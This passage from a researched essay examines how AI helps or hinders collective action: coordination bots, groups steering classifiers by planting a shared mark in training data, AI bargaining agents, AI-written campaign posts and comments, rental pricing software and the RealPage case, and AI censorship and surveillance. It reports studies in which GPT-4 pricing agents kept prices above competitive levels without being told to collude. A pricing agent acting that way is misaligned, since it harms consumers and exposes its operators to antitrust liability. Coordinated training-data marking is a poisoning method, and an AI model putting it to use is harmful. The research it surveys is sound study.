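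Delegating the decision itself to AI is harder. Kosters describes two projects by the political scientist Andy Hall. In one, an AI delegate learned a person's political philosophy and recommended votes that matched her views. In the other, an AI legislature had to divide scarce resources, but it wrote a 10,000-word constitution and made almost no policy. The public also seems to distinguish between help from AI and control by it. In the Global Dialogues, a series of online deliberations in more than 70 countries, 58 percent of participants trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives, but only 37 percent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government.

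### Coordination in networks

People who share a goal can still hinder each other. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), with about 4,000 participants. Each person in a network of 20 chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' colours. Everyone won if no two neighbours had the same colour. A group can easily get stuck because people who don't clash with their own neighbours see no reason to change colour, even if changing would resolve a clash elsewhere.

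In some networks, the researchers replaced three of the people with simple bots. The bots usually chose colours that avoided clashes, but occasionally picked one at random. When these bots had central positions, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 percent. Their random choices broke up arrangements that worked locally but were blocking a solution for the whole group. The bots could neither talk nor learn, so the improvement did not come from better communication. But everyone in this game wanted the same result, and nobody could gain by free riding.

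In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kevin McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could reduce free riding. Groups of 16 people played for real money on a network, and each could pay to benefit their neighbours or keep the money. Between rounds, an AI "social planner", trained on simulated players to encourage cooperation, recommended which connections to make or break. By the end of the game, 77.7 percent of people in groups with the planner were cooperating, compared with 42.8 percent in networks that never changed.

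The planner tended to move free riders into small neighbourhoods where almost everyone cooperated, and many then started cooperating too. Earlier strategies had instead cut free riders off from cooperative players. Cooperation was much higher in the 13 groups with the planner than in the 11 with fixed networks, although these are small samples. This is the most direct evidence in this section that AI can reduce free riding as well as make communication easier.

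However, a real workforce would have to let the planner influence who deals with whom. The planner encouraged cooperation because its developers chose that objective, and an employer could choose a different one. It improved the group's results but gave members no control over its objective.

### Acting together on a learning system

People can also act together to change how an AI system treats them. A small group can often influence a learning system that barely responds to any single user. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar et al., 2023) studies the example of a freelancing platform that trains a classifier to recognize skills from resumes. Some freelancers agree to add the same unusual mark to their resumes and to make sure the training data label those resumes with a particular skill. The classifier learns to associate the mark with the skill, and then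 gives the label to others who use the mark.

Let *α* be the share of people who take part and *ξ* (xi) the share of ordinary resumes that already have the mark. Let Δ be the largest margin by which another label is more likely than the desired one when an ordinary resume has the mark. If the classifier always chooses the most likely label given its training data, then

success rate ≥ 1 − Δ*ξ*(1 − *α*) / *α*.

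The success rate is the chance that a random person would get the desired label by adding the mark. Hardt and colleagues also give a version for imperfect classifiers, which they corrected in 2024.

The group can be small because it competes only with ordinary resumes that have the mark, not with everyone on the platform. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, if one ordinary resume in 1,000 has the mark, the group is guaranteed a success rate of at least 50 percent with 0.2 percent of users and at least 90 percent with 1 percent. If only one ordinary resume in 10,000 has the mark, 0.1 percent of users, or 100 people on a platform with 100,000, is enough to guarantee 90 percent.

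Hardt and colleagues tested the idea by training language models more than 2,000 times on almost 30,000 real resumes. A group could achieve near-perfect success by changing fewer than 100 resumes and their labels, but it needed to change a few hundred when it could edit only the text. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they picked up the new pattern more reliably.

Individual empowerment scores can miss this power. Suppose 150 people put the same mark on their resumes, all with the same label, and 100 ordinary resumes already have that mark with a different label. The group outvotes the ordinary resumes, but each member has 0 bits of empowerment over the result because the group would win without them. The same is true of a worker in a strike that has more people than it needs.

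Other researchers have applied the idea to music and gig work. A fan who changes one playlist has little effect on what a streaming service recommends, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that many fans who coordinate can make a little-known artist more visible. The recommendations of other songs hardly change, and the fans need few technical skills. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions affect the people they are about, mentions strategies for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. In a campaign called #DeclineNow, DoorDash delivery drivers urged each other to reject low-paying orders so that the app would offer more.

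*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that a platform's algorithm can withstand manipulation by any single user and still be manipulated by a group. Members can also pool their data to work out which strategy will succeed. Larger platforms may be more vulnerable, presumably because a group making up the same share of users has more data to learn from.

Groups can also interfere with each other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups acting on one system. In simplified form, a group succeeds if its support for a label exceeds the combined opposition from other groups and non-members. Suppose one group, 3 percent of users, attaches a mark to one label, and a second group, 2 percent of users, attaches the same mark to another.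 Data from a further 0.5 percent, who belong to neither group, also favour the second label. The first group succeeds because its 3 percent exceeds the opposing 2.5 percent, but it would fail if the second group grew to 2.8 percent. If both groups chose the same label, their numbers would add up.

Privacy protections can also weaken groups. Differential privacy is a way of training a model that limits how much any one person's data can affect it, and Battiloro and colleagues note that it can make collective action less successful. A common guarantee is that one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. For *k* people, the limit is *e*^(*kε*), so a guarantee meant for individuals also limits small groups. If *ε* is 0.01, one person can change a probability by at most about 1 percent, and 100 people can multiply it by at most about 2.7.

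These studies show how much leverage people would have if they organized, but not that they would organize. Hardt and colleagues edited the resumes themselves, and the platform in their model does not react to the group. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes in its review of the field that free riding also remains a problem. A freelancer who hears about the mark can use it to get the label without helping train the classifier.

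### Bargaining through AI agents

The proposals are more ambitious than the experiments. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could negotiate for people over harms that are now too small and scattered to bargain about. His proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people could settle such problems by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing.

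Suppose a depot gains $600 a week from night deliveries, and the noise costs 1,000 neighbours $1 a week each. If the depot has a legal right to make the noise, the neighbours could each pay it 70 cents a week to stop. The depot would be $100 a week better off, and the neighbours $300 in total. Today the bargaining would cost far more than these gains, but AI agents might do it for almost nothing. In Krier's proposal, the law would limit what agents may do, companies could add their own rules, and users would decide the rest.

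The research organization Forethought similarly expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone, work through disagreements and hold each other to account. Accountability matters because a deal does little good if nobody can tell who is keeping it. AI could, for example, check whether the depot's trucks stayed off the road at night.

People still have an incentive to free ride when bargaining is easy, and good agents might make free riding more common. A neighbour whose agent claims that she doesn't mind the noise saves 70 cents and still gets a quiet street if the others pay. In 1990, the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a related result for a shared good whose cost grows in proportion to the size of the group, where each member alone knows what the good is worth to her and anyone can refuse to take part. As the group grows,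 the chance that any voluntary scheme pays for the good falls towards zero, even if the good is worth more to the group than it costs. This holds however easily the members can communicate.

Giving the neighbours a right to quiet creates a different problem if the depot needs everyone's consent. Even if each of the 1,000 neighbours' agents independently accepts a fair offer 99.9 percent of the time, all of them accept only 37 percent of the time. A majority vote would avoid this but would bind people who voted no. Pledges that take effect only when enough others sign, like those in Heitzig's climate proposal, are a more promising use of agents, although each person may still hope others will sign instead.

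Bargaining also favours people with more money, since what someone will pay for quiet depends partly on what she can afford. People who can afford better AI agents, or write better instructions for them, might also get better deals. In a 2025 competition organized by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, agents following instructions from different people took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, but dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for their side.

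A reader who commented on Forethought's proposal also objected that the same tools could make collusion more efficient, and that power could pass to whoever controls the system people negotiate through. The second objection is more serious for large groups, because a thousand neighbours can hardly check whether a shared negotiating service has shown them every possible deal, and a small bias in the options it suggests could affect all of them.

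### Tools that write members' posts

Political campaigns already use software that coordinates what supporters post online. An organizer decides on a message, and AI rewrites it in a different style for each supporter, who posts it from their own account. The posts look independent, so readers and platforms can't easily tell that they have a common source. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". One of its examples is LogiVote, which has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

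They set out two views of such coordination hubs. On the critical view, supporters become "cognitive proxies" who approve words and aims that someone else chose. Readers may also mistake one organizer's opinion for that of thousands of people. On the favourable view, supporters are "unionizing" their influence. Residents who oppose a company's plans may go unnoticed online beside its paid advertising when they post alone, but people may notice them if they post together. AI can also help people express opinions they struggle to put into words. Under a repressive government, a hub could publish thousands of messages at once, so that nobody has to risk speaking first.

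Kunst and colleagues think the favourable view would be credible if a hub met four conditions:

- Groups with little money can use it on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Members can see who is behind each message, who pays for it and what it is for.
- Members can make real changes to what they post.
- The operator is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

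They conclude that commercial hubs fail all four. Part of their evidence comes from companies' marketing, which may exaggerate what the products can do, and they acknowledge that such campaigns have an uncertain effect on public opinion. They argue for regulation because the coordination is secret, and they propose that commercial hubs register as political action committees, the US bodies that raise and spend money on campaigns.

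The four conditions are sensible, but they don't cover who chooses the aim. A hub could be cheap, open about its funding and willing to let members edit every post while its operator still picked every cause. Its members would be like the ten workers who all walk out when their leader calls a strike and never otherwise, and most of the new power would belong to the operator. A hub adds more to the members' own coordination capacity if they can propose causes, vote on them and replace the operator.

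### Mobilizing people and building organizations

Even a hub that its members control may be good only at producing bursts of activity. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that digital tools let movements grow quickly without the slow work that earlier movements had to do first. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport and supplies for about 250,000 people, drawing on years of experience in the civil rights movement. That work also taught them to make decisions together and settle disputes.

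Tufekci contrasts this with protests such as those in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, which attracted huge crowds within days. The protesters had no accepted way to choose representatives or decide whether to accept a government offer. Tufekci calls the result a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating its first tactic because it cannot agree on another. She also argues that a march of the same size may now worry a government less, because a large march was once a sign of an organization that could do much more.

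Her argument rests on comparisons between movements that differed in many other ways, including how harshly governments treated them, so it can't show how much of the difference came from technology. But it explains how the VK and mobile phone studies could be right about turnout even if protesters didn't become more likely to get what they wanted.

*Beyond Numbers* (Han, McKenna and Oyakawa, 2021) studies organizations that had unusual success in building power for Black and brown communities in the United States. It questions the common assumption that the main challenge is to turn out as many people as possible. A community that stands behind a leader does more than vote, rally or march once, so the study also looks at whether an organization had gained a seat where decisions were made, influenced the terms of debate, or changed how people understood an issue.

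Because Han and colleagues chose exceptional successes to study, their work can show what lasting power looks like but not how often organizing produces it. Their measures would still help judge AI tools, which developers might otherwise evaluate by counting messages and sign-ups.

Suppose an app recruits the 1,000 tenants for a rent strike in a single weekend, and the landlord offers half of what they asked for. An AI mediator could help them work out whether most of them want to accept. If they vote to hold out, the tenants who wanted the deal must decide whether to keep withholding their rent, and the others must decide whether to trust them to do so. They would have some reason to if they had already won a smaller dispute together, but very little if they had only joined that weekend.

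## AI that helps firms and other small groups act together

A few landlords can also use AI to act together. Like the three firms in the organizing-cost model, they don't need easier communication to organize. Their main obstacles are antitrust law and the incentive to undercut each other. If three landlords agree to raise rents, any one of them can fill her empty flats by charging less than the other two. They have to settle on a price, notice who departs from it and discourage departures, and the law forbids them to arrange any of this. Pricing software can do much of it for them, sometimes without their ever speaking to each other.

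### High prices with and without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain competition, not high prices themselves. Rivals who merely watch each other and decide not to undercut are usually within the law, so it matters how software leads to a high price.

Sellers may pool private data. A landlord who knows that her rivals are nearly full, for example, has less reason to fear that they will undercut her. Sellers may also take advice from the same company, which could work out the prices that maximize their combined profit. Or each seller may use its own algorithm, which may learn by trial and error that cutting prices isn't profitable.

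An adviser shared by several firms could even raise prices by mistake. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimated that an apartment building loses about 3.3 percent of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1 percent. If all the buildings in their data raise rents by 1 percent, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because tenants have fewer cheaper places to go. Software that tests higher rents in many buildings at once could therefore underestimate how much demand a building would lose by raising its rent alone. It would then recommend higher rents to everyone, although nobody had told it to coordinate.

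### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The best-known simulations come from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated sellers set prices over and over, each using Q-learning, a simple method that learns from experience which action pays best in each situation. The algorithms could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

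profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If competition would give a seller $100 and a shared monopoly $150, a profit gain of 85 percent means she earns $142.50. The algorithms typically reached 70 to 90 percent. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price, so the cut was unprofitable. The profit gain was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four, so small groups had an advantage here too.

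These algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than a thousand years to complete 500,000 rounds, although a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first. Language models avoid this delay. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that they are already broadly trained and that firms can direct them with ordinary written instructions.

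In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two competing sellers pricing agents based on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw the recent market history and its own notes from earlier rounds, then set a price. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and they often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit and lower when they added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A firm could therefore charge collusive prices because of an instruction that seems harmless to its lawyers.

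Agents can also avoid competing by specializing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of each product to supply, and they divided the market between them.

Later work suggests that this cooperation is fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that similar language-model agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 percent when one agent was less patient than the other, and to 7 percent when one had better data. Adding more sellers also broke up the collusion. Real competitors differ in patience and data, so the simulations probably exaggerate the danger of collusion in markets with many varied firms and are a better guide to markets with two or three similar ones.

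Assad, Clark and colleagues found that German petrol stations raised prices after adopting pricing software if they had a local competitor, but not if they had none. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, puts the increase in profit margins at roughly 28 percent where there were two stations and both had adopted the software. If the software had only helped stations judge demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

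### What RealPage's software did

The largest real case involves a shared adviser, RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords and property managers. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A third, Lease Rent Options, used data that landlords entered themselves.

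The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies to the case. It alleged that RealPage's pricing software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival landlords discussed pricing strategies. If the allegations are right, the software helped landlords coordinate by suggesting prices and making rivals' behaviour easier to predict, and the meetings helped by letting them see that others were following the same approach.

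RealPage says in its defence that the software mostly responds to conditions in each building. In a published FAQ, it wrote that a property's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents", and that it used other landlords' data only in aggregated, anonymized form to estimate how tenants respond to prices. Landlords could also change or ignore its recommendations, though they reportedly accepted them 80 to 90 percent of the time. High acceptance doesn't prove collusion, since landlords would also accept good advice about how to compete.

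Shared software can concentrate a market even when its ownership is scattered. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a hundred equal firms score 100 and three equal firms score about 3,333. Calder-Wang and Kim found a score below 80 for building owners in the cities they studied, but nearly 3,000 for pricing software in Seattle. The Justice Department considers a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

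### Estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim compared rents and occupancy in buildings with and without the software from 2005 to 2019. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty flats. This is good evidence that the software made rents respond faster to the market, which sometimes helped tenants.

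To test for coordination as well, Calder-Wang and Kim used a model of where people choose to rent. They worked out what each building's running costs would have to be if its landlord maximized her own profit, and then if all users of the same software maximized their combined profit. Changes in the competition a building faces can affect its rent, but they shouldn't affect unrelated changes in its costs. If an assumption about how landlords set rents implies that they do, it is probably wrong.

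For 2009 to 2017, the test significantly favoured joint profit maximization among users of the same product. It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of YieldStar and users of Lease Rent Options, which belonged to a different company until RealPage bought it in December 2017. This makes it less likely that landlords were coordinating in some other way.

The estimated effect was $25 a month per flat in 2019, or $53 if all of RealPage's customers had coordinated as one group. Across about 4.2 million flats, $25 comes to roughly $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its monthly total.) *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a higher estimate of $70 a month. The total for 2023 was more than $3.8 billion, according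 to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

The two estimates are not independent, because the White House economists took renters' sensitivity to price from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), they acknowledge that they held this sensitivity fixed, although economic theory predicts that it changes as rents rise. They also aimed to measure only the harm from coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim's data are annual and end before RealPage introduced AI Revenue Management in 2020. Their figure may be too low, because it leaves out other landlords who raised their own rents in response.

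Calder-Wang and Kim also couldn't see the algorithms, so they can't tell whether anyone meant to coordinate. Their slides describe the results as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Calder-Wang has since begun work with other economists on separating the effects of collusion from those of better information, which can change prices even when every landlord competes.

Doane and colleagues doubt that coordination could have raised rents much. They say the best published estimate is an increase of about 1.5 percent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. Average US apartment occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026, and a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so landlords have little competition to suppress. Sharing data could even lower rents. A landlord who learns that the building next door has ten empty apartments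 may cut her rent to compete for tenants, and her rival may then do the same.

This explains why the effect could be small, but the argument that shared data lowers rents rests on a theoretical model. Calder-Wang and Kim found that users of the software charged more and had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used it, the opposite of what stronger competition would produce. Two of the four economists have also consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. On balance, the evidence supports the view that coordination raised rents modestly, but it is much weaker on whether the landlords had an unlawful agreement.

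### The settlements and the law in late 2026

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026. Its main terms are:

- When recommending a rent, the software may not use competitors' private data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
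- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- Any limits on rent changes must treat increases and decreases alike, and each landlord must set them separately.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data or discuss pricing strategies at its meetings.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

Real Estate News (2025) reported that RealPage paid no penalty or damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) supports the settlement's goals but questions whether its terms will achieve them. Doane and colleagues object, by contrast, that the limits on recent and local data remove information that could help landlords compete. The terms address the most direct way of sharing information, but rival landlords can still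 take advice from the same company, so a shared model could keep pushing their rents in the same direction.

Tenants have also recovered some money. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to class-action settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. That equals about three and a half months of the extra rent, by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. The settlements cover tenants from October 2018 to November 2025.

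No court has decided whether the landlords and RealPage broke the law, and several cases continue. States told a federal court in September 2026 that the Justice Department's deal did not end their own claims. A judge in the Tennessee litigation had ruled in July that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders but not damages for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled its March 2027 trial date.

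Some legislators have acted without waiting for the courts. New York and California were the first states to ban setting rents with such software, and Seattle imposes a $7,500 fine each time a landlord uses it, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). New York's ban took effect in December 2025, and RealPage has sued to block it.

AI can also help the authorities catch cartels. Huber and Imhof, in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019), trained algorithms on the patterns of bids for Swiss construction contracts. The algorithms correctly classified more than 80 percent of new cases as collusive or competitive. That is accurate enough to choose which cases to investigate, but not to convict anyone. If 50 of 1,000 contracts are rigged and the algorithm classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly, it flags 40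 rigged contracts and 190 honest ones. Calder-Wang and Kim similarly suggest their test could help justify a closer investigation.

### When a tenant's score would fall

The balance of power between landlords and tenants can change even while every tenant keeps the same choice of homes. Suppose three landlords own all the flats in a town, and rents rise from $1,500 to $1,600 a month only if all three hold out for the increase. If each holds out independently with a probability of 0.5, they succeed 0.5³ = 12.5 percent of the time. If shared software raises each landlord's probability to 0.95, they succeed 0.95³ = 85.7 percent of the time. This calculation uses the aggregate power formula for a group that needs everyone to take part. With the same probability of 0.95 each, thirty landlords would all hold out only 21 percent of the time.

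A tenant can still rent from any of the three landlords, so her empowerment over where she lives stays at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But the average rent she can expect has risen from $1,512.50 to about $1,586.

Her score falls if the calculation includes something she can no longer afford. Suppose she has $1,900 a month for rent and an optional $350 evening course. At the lower rent she can choose any flat with or without the course, which makes six outcomes, or 2.58 bits. At the higher rent she can't afford the course and has 1.58 bits. Her average score, weighted by the chance of each rent, drops from 2.46 to 1.73 bits. With $2,000 a month, she could take the course at either rent, so her score would not change even though she was paying more.

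Heitzig and Potham's measure can respond more directly. Suppose a tenant has two possible goals, having a home and paying no more than $1,500 for it. She can always reach the first, but her chance of reaching the second falls from 87.5 to 14.3 percent. Suppose a landlord's possible goals are low rents, which she can always bring about by undercutting the other two landlords, and high rents, which require the other two to keep their rents high as well. With ζ = 2, the scores are as follows.

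| Person | Score without the software | Score with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenant | 0.82 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Each landlord | 0.09 bits | 0.86 bits |

With 300 tenants and three landlords, the plain sum falls by about 235 bits. A per-person sum can therefore reflect a rise in one group's coordination capacity through the harm it does to other people, provided the list of goals includes the rent they pay. The total alone would not reveal the cause, because tenants' scores would fall just as far if a new property tax made the higher rent equally likely. The landlords' scores would help distinguish coordination from the tax, because only coordination gives each landlord a better chance of getting high rents when she wants them.

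### Letters and comments written with AI

Small groups with money have long been able to hire lobbyists. AI also makes it easier for them to look like large groups. If 20,000 people each spend 15 minutes writing to an official, they spend 5,000 hours in total. A campaign can reduce each person's effort to a click by having AI draft a different letter for every supporter, much as coordination hubs do with posts.

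In June 2025, the board of Southern California's regional air-quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters towards electric ones. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a public affairs consultant had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software. When agency staff contacted a handful of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written the messages.

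The report does not establish that the comments changed the vote, and too few people replied to show how many of the 20,000 were false. Many real residents also opposed the rules. Campaigns can also fake support without advanced AI. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of fake comments to a federal agency in 2017. AI makes such campaigns harder to detect because officials can no longer find them just by looking for repeated wording.

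### Central control inside large organizations

A group with a leader and formal procedures still has to direct its members. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), argues that AI will make it easier to do this from the centre. The paper starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because much of the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. For example, a café manager knows which customers will come in on a rainy day, but her head office does not. AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that head office can use, and can process far more data at once.

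Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and *N* local managers. Headquarters can handle information about *K* of the managers' businesses at a time. Let *λ* be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her business with others, and *α* the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more efficient whenever

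*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

In an example with ten cafés and an *α* of one half, if headquarters can handle only four cafés, coordination has to make effort about 4.0 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, 1.6 times is enough. These levels are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better below them.

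Companies were using information technology to centralize decisions before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases don't show how often better information technology centralizes decisions. Large retailers also grew for other reasons, including their bargaining power over suppliers.

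Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several forces that work against centralization. AI may handle rare situations badly, distant controllers may react too slowly, and the law may require a person on site to make decisions. AI can also give local managers knowledge that only headquarters used to have. They still expect much more centralization if AI becomes capable enough, and they warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

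A plain per-person sum could miss this shift. Suppose ten managers each choose one of four menus, so each has 2 bits and the total is 20. If an executive at headquarters chooses all ten menus instead, she has 20 bits and the managers have none, so the total is still 20. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with little power, so its total falls from −1.81 to −3.32 bits (with ξ = 1 and the executive counted in both cases).

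In their model of central ownership, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that managers can form a coalition only if headquarters belongs to it. Their result therefore compares central control with managers who work separately, and does not cover managers who use AI to coordinate directly with each other.

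## AI that hinders joint action or makes it less effective

Employers and governments can also use AI against people who try to act together. They can make organizing more costly, for example by finding out who is planning a strike and dismissing them. They can also reduce their dependence on people who might refuse to cooperate, for example by having AI do the strikers' work. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, higher costs can stop a group from acting however much its members want the result. Lower dependence means that the target doesn't give way even if every member acts.

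People can lose power in either way without AI taking control of anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A group can lose control in this sense simply because its members can no longer come together to choose a goal.

Deterring some people can be enough to stop everyone. Suppose a strike will succeed if at least six of a worker's nine colleagues join her. If each colleague is 90 percent likely to strike, success is almost certain. If fear of dismissal lowers each colleague's chance of striking to 60 percent, the chance of success falls to 48 percent. If she strikes only when success is more likely than not, she will stay at work, even if she isn't afraid herself.

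### Censorship aimed at collective action

The best-known study of Chinese censorship, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013), suggests that the government worries more about people acting together than about criticism. In the first half of 2011, King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could delete them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared.

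The posts covered 85 topics, from an online video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. King and colleagues found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. They compared the share of posts that censors removed during a burst with the share at other times. When the event involved protest or could cause it, the share removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point when the event was a government policy and by 4 points when it was other news.

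During protest-related events, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticized it. They also removed many posts about a false, nonpolitical rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation, which had caused a rush to buy salt. The only other subjects censored as heavily were pornography and criticism of the censors.

This pattern makes sense if people hide their political preferences, as Kuran argued. News of a protest shows them that others are ready to act, which they can't learn from one person's complaint about a policy. But the study could not measure self-censorship or the effect of arrests, so people may have been less free to criticize than the surviving posts suggest.

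The same team later ran an experiment in which they wrote their own posts and tracked which ones censors removed. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that both studies pointed to collective action as the main target. The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the surviving criticism in the original data concerned policies the government had asked for comments on. If so, censors tolerate less criticism than the first study implied, but they still have a strong interest in stopping joint action.

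In 2011, Chinese censors did most of their work by hand. Some websites employed up to 1,000 censors, and most removals happened within a day of posting. King and colleagues thought that no machine-learning system of the time could come close to the censors' accuracy. By late 2025, AI was doing much of the work, according to *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). AI systems can now delete banned material within seconds, and large companies such as Tencent and Baidu sell these systems to smaller companies. Such fast deletion stops a call to protest from reaching thousands of people who also know that others have seen it, as it could if it stayed up for a day.

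The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the report, but the evidence is mixed. More than 100 job advertisements showed that companies still hire people to make the political and cultural judgements that AI gets wrong.

### Facial recognition and protest

It is hard to tell whether surveillance reduces protest, because governments buy more of it where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used weather to get around this problem. They first confirmed that Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. They then identified weather conditions that make unrest more likely when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country, and tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

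An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from almost no reduction to about half. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI bought by other parts of local government made no significant difference, so the result is unlikely to be explained by police buying more AI in richer or better-run places.

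A larger study presented in August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras and compared their locations with the sites of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests, but they discouraged protest within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a little further away.

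Both studies suggest that AI matters mainly because it can identify people. Police can watch a crowd without facial recognition, but with it they can find the organizers before the next protest. Removing the organizers can leave everyone else unable to act, as in the earlier example of nine workers connected only through one organizer. AI can also give police earlier warning. The Chinese company Dahua has sold cameras that alert police when someone unfurls a banner, according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*.

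Surveillance may deter people less over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but less so once they get used to it and reassess the risk of punishment. This decline is more plausible for minor rules than for organizing a protest, where a single arrest can remind everyone of the danger.

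### Monitoring during union drives

The advocacy group EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" for employers' use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove union organizers. In 2025, the sociologist Teke Wiggin published a detailed study of one case, the campaign at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Wiggin interviewed dozens of workers and obtained records from the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees union elections.

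As Boguslaw (2025) reports in The American Prospect, Wiggin found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices workers used to do their jobs and the app they needed for shifts and pay. Some workers thought questions on the devices were meant to identify union supporters. The company also had a programme that monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and planned strikes.

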